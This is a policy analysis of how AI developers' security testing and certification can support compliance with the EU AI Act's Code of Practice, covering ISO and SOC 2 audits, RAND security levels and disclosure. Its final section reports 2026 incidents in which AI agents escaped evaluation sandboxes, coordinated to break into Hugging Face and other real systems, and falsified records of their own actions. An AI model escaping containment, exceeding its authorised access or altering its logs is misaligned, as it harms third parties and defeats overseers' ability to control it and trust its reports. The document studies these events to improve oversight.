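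A provider that hasn't signed the Code has no five-day deadline, but Article 55(1)(c) still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). If it took three weeks, it would have to explain why that delay was reasonable when Signatories have five days to report.

The breach is also a reason to update the Model Report and to assess the Framework immediately instead of waiting until 1 March 2028. If the company concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to make the risk acceptable before it continues to develop, sell or use the model. This may involve adding security mitigations or withdrawing the model from sale, though withdrawal doesn't prevent anyone from using a stolen copy.

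The results of the May 2026 exercise don't all go out of date together:

| Finding from May 2026 | After the flaw in May 2027 | After the new version in August | After the breach in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers couldn't enter the data centre | Still useful | Useful for criminals, but not for an intelligence service | Still useful for criminals, unless the investigation finds that the intruder had physical access |
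| Testers couldn't get past the login system | Out of date until the company retests it | Replaced by the retest, if there was one | In doubt until the company knows how the intruder used the stolen account |
| Testers couldn't reach the weights from an engineer's laptop | Usable only if this route doesn't rely on the faulty software | Weak evidence about the new attacker | Unusable, because an intruder reached them through an engineer's account |

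By May 2027, a year-old test is still good evidence about the doors and guards, because they have barely changed. But the company may still not be testing often enough. If it had run no exercise since May 2026, it would struggle to describe its red-teaming as "frequent", even if some of the old findings still held.

### Whether a test result should expire

A small calculation shows how quickly a good result can lose its value. Suppose thorough testing leaves only a 5% chance that a company's defences are weak. Each month there is then a fixed chance, p, that a new system, a careless setting or an undiscovered flaw makes strong defences weak without anyone noticing. If weak defences stay weak, the chance that they are weak after n months is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − p)^n. The values of p here are invented:

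| Monthly chance of an unnoticed failure | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 16% | 25% |
| 3% | 21% | 34% | 54% |
| 10% | 50% | 73% | 92% |

A year-old security test result is fairly reassuring for a system that rarely changes but almost useless for one that engineers constantly rebuild, so a single validity period for all tests would not suit both.

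Brundage and colleagues suggest reassessing faster-changing matters more often. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, including a company's general security posture, once or twice a year. They would review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving a finding a time limit, as an alternative to withdrawing it when its conditions no longer hold.

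Having a finding expire when specific conditions change is more precise than setting an expiry date. A finding about encryption keys could lapse when the company replaces its key system but remain valid if the company changes only its payroll software. Somebody has to notice each change and decide whether it matters, however, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on which changes to AI systems should trigger a new review. They also caution auditors against overreacting. If every minor software update cancelled a result, testers would keep repeating old work and companies would soon ignore the warnings.

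Conditions about the company's own systems also don't cover changes elsewhere. The Commission's action plan cites research by the UK AI Security Institute which found that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading AI models can complete unaided has been doubling over months rather than years. A time limit makes the company reassess its security after such changes, and after any unnoticed changes inside the company.

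It is probably best for a result to lapse when a listed condition changes or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. For red-teaming of the route to the weights, 12 months looks like a generous maximum. An expired result can still help testers decide where to look, but the provider shouldn't use it as current evidence that the Security Goal is met.

The Code already offers a way to do this. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and the occurrence of any of them is a ground for updating the report. A provider could list the replacement of its key system, the release of a much stronger hacking model, and the passing of 12 months without a new red-team exercise. If any of these happened, the provider would have to give the AI Office a revised case, which would be hard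 to write without a new test.

But providers choose the conditions, and those that want to avoid testing can leave them vague. A common time limit would have to come from the AI Office. The European Commission's FAQ says the Office will review the Code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. Signatories can decide whether to sign the revised text and can leave the Code at any time, so some could drop out if it sets a strict testing interval.

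## What security certificates and standards do and do not establish

Many technology companies already pay outside auditors to check their security routines, and a provider may offer the resulting certificate to the AI Office as evidence. A full certification scheme supplies three things:

- **Criteria** that the audited company did not choose.
- **An accredited assessor**, who judges the company against those criteria.
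- **A legal effect**, so that passing or failing changes what the company may do or has to prove.

A roadworthiness test for cars has three parts. The law sets the minimum depth of tyre tread, an authorised garage measures it, and the owner of a car that fails can't legally keep driving it. No existing scheme for the security of AI developers has all three parts, although several have one or two.

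### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for "information security management systems", meaning the policies, roles and routines that organisations use to handle their security risks. Its fixed requirements are mostly about management. The organisation must assess its risks, put people in charge of them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

The standard also lists 93 controls, such as logging and the review of access rights. An organisation applies the ones it finds necessary in its own risk assessment and explains in a "Statement of Applicability" why it left out the rest. It also decides how much risk to accept and which departments, sites and systems the certificate covers.

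An accredited certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation follows its own rules. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The standard doesn't expressly require a penetration test, and the auditors don't try to break in. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation had a working system for managing security within the scope it chose.

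### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report, which American customers often ask for, is a licensed accounting firm's opinion on a company's description of a system and on the controls that protect it. Strictly speaking, it is not a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria in five categories, of which only security is compulsory. The company decides which system to describe and writes its own controls to meet the criteria.

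For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether a company's controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If one control is that the company closes the accounts of departing staff within a day, the auditor might pick some former employees and check when their accounts were closed.

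A Type II report is better evidence, but the samples it relies on can miss failures. If 500 people left during the period and the company forgot to close the accounts of 20 of them, a random sample of 25 leavers would include none of those 20 about 35% of the time.

A company can also leave its suppliers' controls out of its SOC 2 report (the "carve-out" method). If the weights are stored in a cloud host's data centre, the auditor then assumes that the host's physical and technical controls work, and a reader has to get the host's own report to check them. The auditor can also issue a "qualified" opinion, which means they found a significant problem. A provider's announcement that it has a SOC 2 report does not, on its own, show what the report covers or what the auditor concluded.

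### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. It covers areas including policies on responsible use, assessments of a system's impact on people, the quality of training data, and information for users. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, and the organisation being certified again sets the scope.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the weakest of these documents as evidence of security. A company could carefully assess the social effects of its chatbot and earn the certificate while storing the model's weights on a badly protected server. The certificate is more useful for other duties in the Act, such as assessing systemic risks.

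### Routines and attackers

The auditors check whether controls exist and whether staff carry them out, but none of these audits tests whether ten professionals with several months and EUR 1 million could copy a model's weights. A control can work as described and still be too weak. For example, a company may review every engineer's access each quarter, but the review would not stop a thief who has taken over the laptop of an engineer with legitimate access.

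The certificates still have some value under the Code. Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" as far as these cover the Code's provisions, according to a recital in the European Commission's published text. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit that included patching and access management is decent evidence for the general mitigations in Appendix 4.1, which cover both. It is much weaker evidence that the mitigations together meet the Security Goal.

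### A valid certificate that leaves out the training cluster

A provider might hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for "the development, operation and support of the company's chatbot and programming interface" but train its models on a separate cluster of machines in a rented data centre. The research department runs the cluster with its own login system, and the company left the cluster out of the certificate's scope because no customer uses it.

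The auditors pick 25 former employees and find that the company closed all their accounts on the chatbot's systems in time. They find no serious problems elsewhere and renew the certificate in June.

A company's security certificate can remain valid after a model's weights are stolen, even if nobody lied to the auditors, because the theft may involve only systems outside the certificate's scope. For example, a contractor who left in March might still have a working account on a training cluster that the certificate doesn't cover. In September, a criminal could buy the contractor's old password, log in and copy a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training.

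ISO/IEC 27001 provides a partial safeguard by requiring an organisation to consider, when it sets its scope, how the activities inside depend on those outside. A good auditor would therefore ask how finished weights travel from the cluster to the chatbot's servers. But that question is mainly about whether the chatbot could receive a damaged or altered model, and answering it doesn't bring the cluster into scope.

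The AI Office could identify locations that a certificate doesn't cover by comparing its scope with the register of unreleased weights that the Code calls for. If the register lists twelve locations and only four are within the certificate's scope, the certificate provides no direct evidence about the other eight, which probably hold the newest models. A provider that cites a certificate in its Model Report should therefore attach the scope, the Statement of Applicability and this comparison. A SOC 2 Type II report could also leave out locations, because the company writes the description of the system.

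### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, rather than by management routines. It lists the minimum measures that experts think each level needs. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | Main tests in the benchmark |
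|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | An internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | A review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation; a bug bounty; mock phishing emails |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; red-teaming by an elite outside team |
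| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Automated and manual attempts to extract the weights; physical red-teaming; occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least everything in SL4 |

The definitions are more cautious at the highest level. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND did not think that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

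The Code doesn't name a level, but SL3 is the closest match to the minimum Security Goal. SL2 isn't enough because the attackers it is meant to stop don't include insiders.

The SL3 benchmark is much more specific about red-teaming than the Code is. The outside team should have a record of finding and exploiting flaws, and enough money for complex attacks. The company should give the team the system's design and code, employee credentials, and any other access that would let it test more of the system. The team should pay special attention to the software through which staff use the weights and to the login system that protects that software. The company's own security team should also run penetration tests continuously.

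SL3 also requires the company to have two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails. Testers try each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. If a red team breaks through the network's defences but can't get past the software that guards the weights, the system fails under SL3, although many companies would report that result as a success for the defenders.

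The Code's assurance clause doesn't correspond to any single RAND security level. RAND requires an accredited outside test from SL2 upwards, whereas the Code calls for outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A provider with adequate internal expertise and no outside review could therefore follow the Code but fall short of SL2. But the Code calls for integrity testing at every provider, while RAND lists it only at SL4. A Model Report that describes the provider's security as "aligned with SL3" is not very informative without an item-by-item comparison.

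### Why a self-declared level is not a certificate

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". At Security Level 3 (SL3), it borrows security measures from the US rules for defence contractors but explicitly leaves out their assessment process. No organisation accredits assessors for the levels or can withdraw SL3 status from a company that no longer meets the requirements.

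A company that claims SL3 may also mean either that its system would probably stop a criminal syndicate, which is the definition of SL3, or that it has carried out the listed measures. It could carry out every measure and still be breached by a syndicate, because the list is only an estimate of the minimum needed.

Some of the SL3 measures would be easy for an assessor to check, such as installing critical security updates on production systems within seven days, letting no more than 20 people make copies of the weights, and having a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the headcount, whichever is larger. It would be harder to check whether a red team is "elite" or its funding "substantial", because those are matters of opinion.

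Even numerical guidance can be inconsistent. To let researchers run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave the secure environment. One example is a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Another is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a cap of, say, 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60% of the model. An assessor who checked the quotas would therefore pass a system that allows 60 times the 1% limit. RAND meant these as illustrations that security teams can adjust to their own systems, but an assessor needs a single limit.

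### Attempts to make the levels checkable

The most detailed attempt so far, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the highest security level. It is a preliminary draft published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier. The group's technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is planning for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, which is about 100 times the staff and 1,000 times the budget of the Code's outside attacker.

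The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of the catalogue's controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills in some of them for everyone. For example, one control covers entrances with two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. The catalogue leaves their locations blank, while the overlay requires them at every entry and exit of a "Red Zone", an area where people or machines may handle protected information. An assessor can check that the doors are there by inspecting the building.

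The draft leaves other requirements unsettled. AI companies must screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but each company sets its own detection thresholds, and the draft acknowledges that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It has no measures specific to AI models that try to copy themselves out, which the Code counts as insiders.

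The draft also lacks an independent assessor. It adapts the US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, but makes the company's chief security officer or site manager the accreditation authority, so an employee approves the employer's own facility. That is reasonable in a planning document for companies that want to start building now, but it wouldn't reassure a regulator.

The draft also does little for a provider whose Security Goal covers only criminals and insiders. Such a provider needs a checkable version of SL3. NIST, the US standards agency, is writing another set of overlays for AI systems. The one outlined in its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. It assumes that the organisation already has NIST's "moderate" set of controls, and it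 isn't designed for a company protecting the weights of a frontier model.

### Certification under the EU's Cybersecurity Act

The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act set up a voluntary security certification framework for digital products, services and processes, and a later amendment added managed security services (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The Commission has to adopt a separate scheme for each field before anything can be certified under it, and it adopted the first, for products such as chips and smart cards, only in January 2024.

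These schemes can require more than paperwork. For a certificate at the "high" level, the Act requires evaluators to use penetration testing to check a product's resistance to skilled attackers. But the certificate covers only the product, so a provider could use certified chips throughout its data centre and still give too many people access to the model's weights.

No scheme under the Act covers the developers of general-purpose AI models as organisations, and the present framework has no category for such a scheme. That could change under the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), proposed in January, which would replace the 2019 law. According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act Review package*, the proposal would extend certification to "the cyber posture of entities", so an assessor could certify a company's overall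 security as well as its products.

That is still some way off. In June 2026 the European Parliament was preparing its first-reading position, according to BILL's legislative tracker *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). Once Parliament and the Council agree on a text, someone still has to write a scheme suited to AI developers, and assessors have to qualify for it.

Industry groups question how well the framework works. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) urged legislators in May to make it "useful". BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) called in July for indicators of how many companies use the schemes and whether security improves. Measuring results is a good idea, even though both groups represent companies that would bear the costs. A scheme for AI developers could, for instance, compare how often red teams reach the model weights at certified and uncertified companies.

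### The legal effect of a harmonised standard

Even a certificate for whole companies wouldn't automatically show that a provider of a model with systemic risk complies with the AI Act. Under Article 42, a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement if it is certified under the Cybersecurity Act, as far as the certificate covers that requirement. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 grants a presumption of compliance only to providers that follow harmonised standards.

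No harmonised standard covers Article 55(1)(d) yet, and European standards bodies have concentrated on the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission requests a harmonised standard from these bodies, which then draft and approve it. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

If there were a standard for Article 55(1)(d), a provider that followed it would be presumed to have adequate security. The Commission would need a reason to conclude otherwise, such as evidence that the provider hadn't followed the standard. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". If the standard covered encryption and access control but did not cover AI models as insider threats, the provider would still have to prove that its sandboxes are adequate.

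Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this means Signatories could no longer rely on the Code for duties that a published standard covers. However, the same paragraph requires "alternative adequate means of compliance" only from providers that follow neither a code nor a standard, which suggests that a code might still have some legal effect. The Commission would probably allow a transition.

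Article 55 doesn't require an outside body to confirm that a provider meets a harmonised standard, so the provider could make that judgement itself unless the standard required an independent test.

| Candidate | Criteria the company did not choose | Accredited assessor | Legal effect under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | Partly: the company sets the scope and selects controls | Yes | None |
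| SOC 2 report | Partly: the company describes the system and writes the controls | A licensed accounting firm | None |
| RAND security level | Yes, but many are open to interpretation | No | None, though the Code names the report as guidance |
| SL5 draft standard | Partly: some values are still blank | No, the company's own security officer approves facilities | None |
| Scheme under the present Cybersecurity Act | Yes, but for products and services, not companies | Yes, for third-party certificates | None |
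| Future harmonised standard | Yes | Only if the standard requires one | Presumption of conformity, as far as it covers the duty |

### Is assurance credible without a fixed standard?

One can argue from this that security assurance under the Code isn't credible at all:

1. A company's statement that its security passed a check gives outsiders a reason to believe it is secure only if the check could have gone badly.
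2. A check can go badly only if somebody other than the company has fixed what counts as failure.
3. Under the Code, the company writes its own Security Goal, chooses its tests and decides how often to run them.
4. Outsiders can't make up for this by examining the evidence, because much of it has to stay secret.
5. Therefore, without a fixed standard, the company's statement gives outsiders little reason to believe that it is secure.

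The premise about secrecy is largely right, although the AI Office can see far more than the public. There is also good reason to worry about companies setting their own terms. A later RAND report on whether the US government should promote stronger security at AI developers notes that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise questions about self-regulation. But the third premise overstates the freedom that the Code gives providers. Every Security Goal must cover insiders and an outside attacker whose size and budget the Code defines, so a provider can't assume a weaker attacker to suit its defences.

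The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a company can fail a check only if someone outside it has defined failure. If a red team's task is to copy a file out of the network, no standard is needed to tell whether it succeeded. The company can still make its own failure unlikely by giving the testers too little time or access, or by sending them to the wrong building. The argument therefore establishes a need for fixed terms for the tests, but not for a fixed list of defences, which is what most security standards contain.

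Opponents of a fixed standard usually point out that standards lag behind attacks. A European standard can take years to write, and AI is already changing, within months, what attackers can do. An outdated standard could do harm, because a company that follows it would have the presumption of conformity and so less reason to do more.

This objection is strong against standards that prescribe products and methods, but much weaker against those that define an attacker. The SL3 definition doesn't need rewriting when criminal syndicates get better tools. The list of measures does, and RAND expected to correct its lists over time. A requirement that testers use the best attack tools available on the day of the test would not go out of date either.

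Another objection is that certification turns into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues list this among the most urgent dangers for audits of AI companies. Audits under the Digital Services Act were already moving toward box-ticking when auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process. Collecting screenshots for an auditor also leaves staff less time to look for real weaknesses.

Checklists do catch some problems, however. RAND considers blind spots the most important concern at SL2, and a complete checklist is a good way to find them. In the earlier example, it would have caught the contractor's forgotten account, provided that the training cluster was in scope. Checklists are much less useful at SL3 and above, because defenders have to assume that the attacker has access or knowledge they didn't expect. A sensible standard would use a checklist for the basics and simulated attacks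 to test the rest.

Finally, expert judgement can be credible without a certificate. Suppose a well-known red team signs a statement that it spent four months attacking every location in the weights register, starting from an engineer's laptop, and failed to extract a dummy file. Most security professionals would find that far more convincing than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The bank tests described earlier are similar in that the authority confirms how the test was run but sets no pass mark.

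But the reader has to know who the experts are and trust them, and experts don't always agree. RAND mentions "significant disagreements in the field" about which systems meet which requirements. It includes decoy files in its SL3 benchmark while noting that many experts consider such traps ineffective. Without common criteria, the AI Office would struggle to compare two companies whose experts used different methods. Expert judgement is therefore more useful for checking whether one company's defences work than for ranking several companies.

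A scheme could accredit experts without prescribing specific defences. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certifications for auditors, with endorsements for specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation for poor work. They also want auditors to define their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. Auditors could update these criteria much faster than a standards committee could. The EU would still have to give the scheme legal effect.

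A single demanding standard could also be unfair to smaller providers. The later RAND report warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers. The SL3 benchmark's minimum of 24 security staff would be half the workforce of a company with 48 employees. If the compute threshold comes to cover hundreds of models, fixed terms for testing would scale more easily than fixed defences. A small company with one model and two storage locations would need a much shorter test than a company with a dozen data centres, even if both faced the same attacker.

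## What developers have disclosed about testing their security

The AI Office can ask a provider for its test reports, but customers, researchers and rival companies have to rely on what the provider chooses to publish.

### The state of disclosure in July 2025

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure in the draft's safety and security section, they collected relevant passages from safety frameworks, model cards (documents describing a model at its release) and similar papers. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. The study dates from the month the Commission published the Code, which makes it a useful baseline.

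This suggests that most of the draft had some precedent in the industry, but it is weak evidence about security testing. The result covers all the measures together, so it doesn't show that five companies had described attacks on their own networks. The draft also gave its examples of security assurance as alternatives, so a company's statement about its bug bounty could be relevant even if the company had never hired an outside reviewer. Five companies out of more than a dozen may also be fewer than half.

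Stelling and colleagues did not try to judge whether any company complied with the law. A passage in a company's framework is evidence only of what the company said, and someone still has to check whether the company did what it described.

A provider that publishes nothing about red-teaming may have done none, or it may have done a great deal and withheld the details, as the Code allows, because it decided they would help attackers. The statement "we regularly red-team our systems" is not a test result, because it gives no date, scope or outcome. A company could truthfully make that statement even after a test in which the testers succeeded completely.

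Brundage and colleagues found the same weakness in public information about AI evaluations, which rarely states the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

### Routine documents

Anthropic has published a lot about its safety and security, but not enough to settle the question of how it tests its security. Its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, gives an overview of its safety and security practices. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models among its priorities. The company also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

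Nobody can test whether a company meets a goal of preventing theft until it specifies which attackers it means and how much they can spend, because attackers range from amateurs to intelligence services. The length of a risk report is also a poor guide to how much it discloses about security, since most of it may concern what the models can do.

Outsiders learned more from the failures of summer 2026 than from developers' stated intentions. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of models that had broken into other organisations' systems while being tested.

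### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the agents escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with their tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

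OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but the agents shared what they learned on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The technical report by OpenAI gives enough dates to reconstruct what the company noticed and when:

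| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used a shared internal service to reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
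| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Had resumed the evaluations on 7 July, after the rebuild |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | Agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and set off an alert | Linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

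Hugging Face therefore discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI realized they were responsible nine days after the break-in started, and 55 days after agents first used the shared service to reach the internet.

OpenAI was also somewhat lucky. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI would probably have learned what had happened from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

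Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely conceded this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand the significance of the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using it in May. The monitoring tools had produced useful alerts, so escalation and judgement were the weaker parts, and a test of the tools alone would not have examined them.

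### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified three cases by the next day. In each case, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The most serious case exposed credentials and several hundred rows of data from a live database.

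The earliest of the three dated from April, at least 12 weeks before Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic had reached two of them when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

These models were working in a test environment run by Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations for AI developers. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and the models' developer, so they did not break out as OpenAI's models did. At least at first, they took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

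Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, but it missed a fourth because the search overlooked a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR and found the missed case, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Anthropic first screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

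Anthropic could have truthfully said on 20 July that it knew of no such incident, and ten days later that it knew of three. Whether a developer has incidents to report depends heavily on how hard it has looked for them. Until a company says whether it searched its evaluation records, and which ones, the lack of a reported incident is weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic has urged other AI companies to run similar reviews.

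Outside evaluators can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A provider that checks only its own test environments will miss problems in those of its suppliers and evaluators.

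### What the two companies disclosed and changed

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat described | Coordinated groups of AI agents, including groups that outside attackers direct | Capable agents in test environments, even ones that hold nothing sensitive |
| Checks before the incidents | "Tested and validated" the sandbox | Had not noticed the open internet connection |
| Outsiders named | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | Irregular and METR |
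| Changes to containment | Stronger sandboxes, two separate layers of network isolation, and far less internet access | Tighter containment, and new rules for outside testers |
| Changes to monitoring | Automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, with round-the-clock alerts to staff | Wider continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts |
| Changes to security testing | Continuous red-teaming by AI agents, still in development | More rigorous checks on suppliers |

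OpenAI's new rule for responders addresses the mistake of 27 June, when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue because nothing required them to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Both companies also took expensive steps. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the newest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. These steps are better evidence that managers took the problem seriously than a promise would be, but they don't show that the new controls work.

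Some of the changes were also unfinished when OpenAI announced them. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI lists tools that it "is developing", including the automated security tests and a system for halting evaluations across the company.

The two layers of network isolation are the most promising change, provided they are independent. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a capable group of agents. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 1%. If both layers rely on the same login service, and most of the risk lies in that service, the chance is closer to 10%. OpenAI's description shows that the company wants the layers to be independent, but confirming that they are would require a test.

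### How much the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, while its own investigation was still running. METR called this an excellent precedent. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

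The reviewers had deep access to a narrow set of events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start of the period OpenAI chose, though nearly everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier escapes during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation, and its planned repairs.

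The reviewers took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR was free to describe the scope and terms, and it stated that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report. METR also acknowledged that the reviewers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions.

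METR probably counts as independent under the Code's definition. But it reviewed the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not OpenAI's security, so a provider could not use METR's report to show that its mitigations meet the Security Goal. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, came closer to reviewing security by helping to validate OpenAI's key findings. However, it worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, and the public account of its contribution comes from OpenAI.

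METR found that some AI agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the evaluation's scoring system would check those records. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. An assessor who samples logs to see what an agent did should therefore prefer records that the agent cannot alter.

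### What had the earlier checks of containment established?

OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the agents escaped it. The post disclosing this doesn't say who ran the test, when, or with what starting access, so an outsider can't tell whether the test was poor or the attack was exceptionally good. The agents combined previously unreported flaws, which a scan for known flaws could not have found.

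The assumptions behind the sandbox were probably a bigger problem than the quality of the test. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but left the agents a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The design also treated each agent as a separate risk. Even a careful test in which one agent attacks one sandbox would miss what hundreds of agents can do by pooling their discoveries.

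The number of attempts mattered too. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that no one could solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. In effect, OpenAI had unintentionally set a very large group of persistent attackers against its own sandbox, with far more effort than most red teams put in.

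The repairs of early July also failed. Responders closed the routes they knew about, and the rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, but agents reached the internet through it by a different route less than 47 hours later. After a break-in like this, it would be safer to keep evaluations off until new testers, or AI agents in a closed copy of the environment, have tried to find another way out.

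Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. If he is right, the Code's requirement that a Security Goal reflect a model's current and expected capabilities would have been a reason to build a stronger sandbox before July. It is less clear that OpenAI could have foreseen the coordination, although agents had been leaving one another notes since May.

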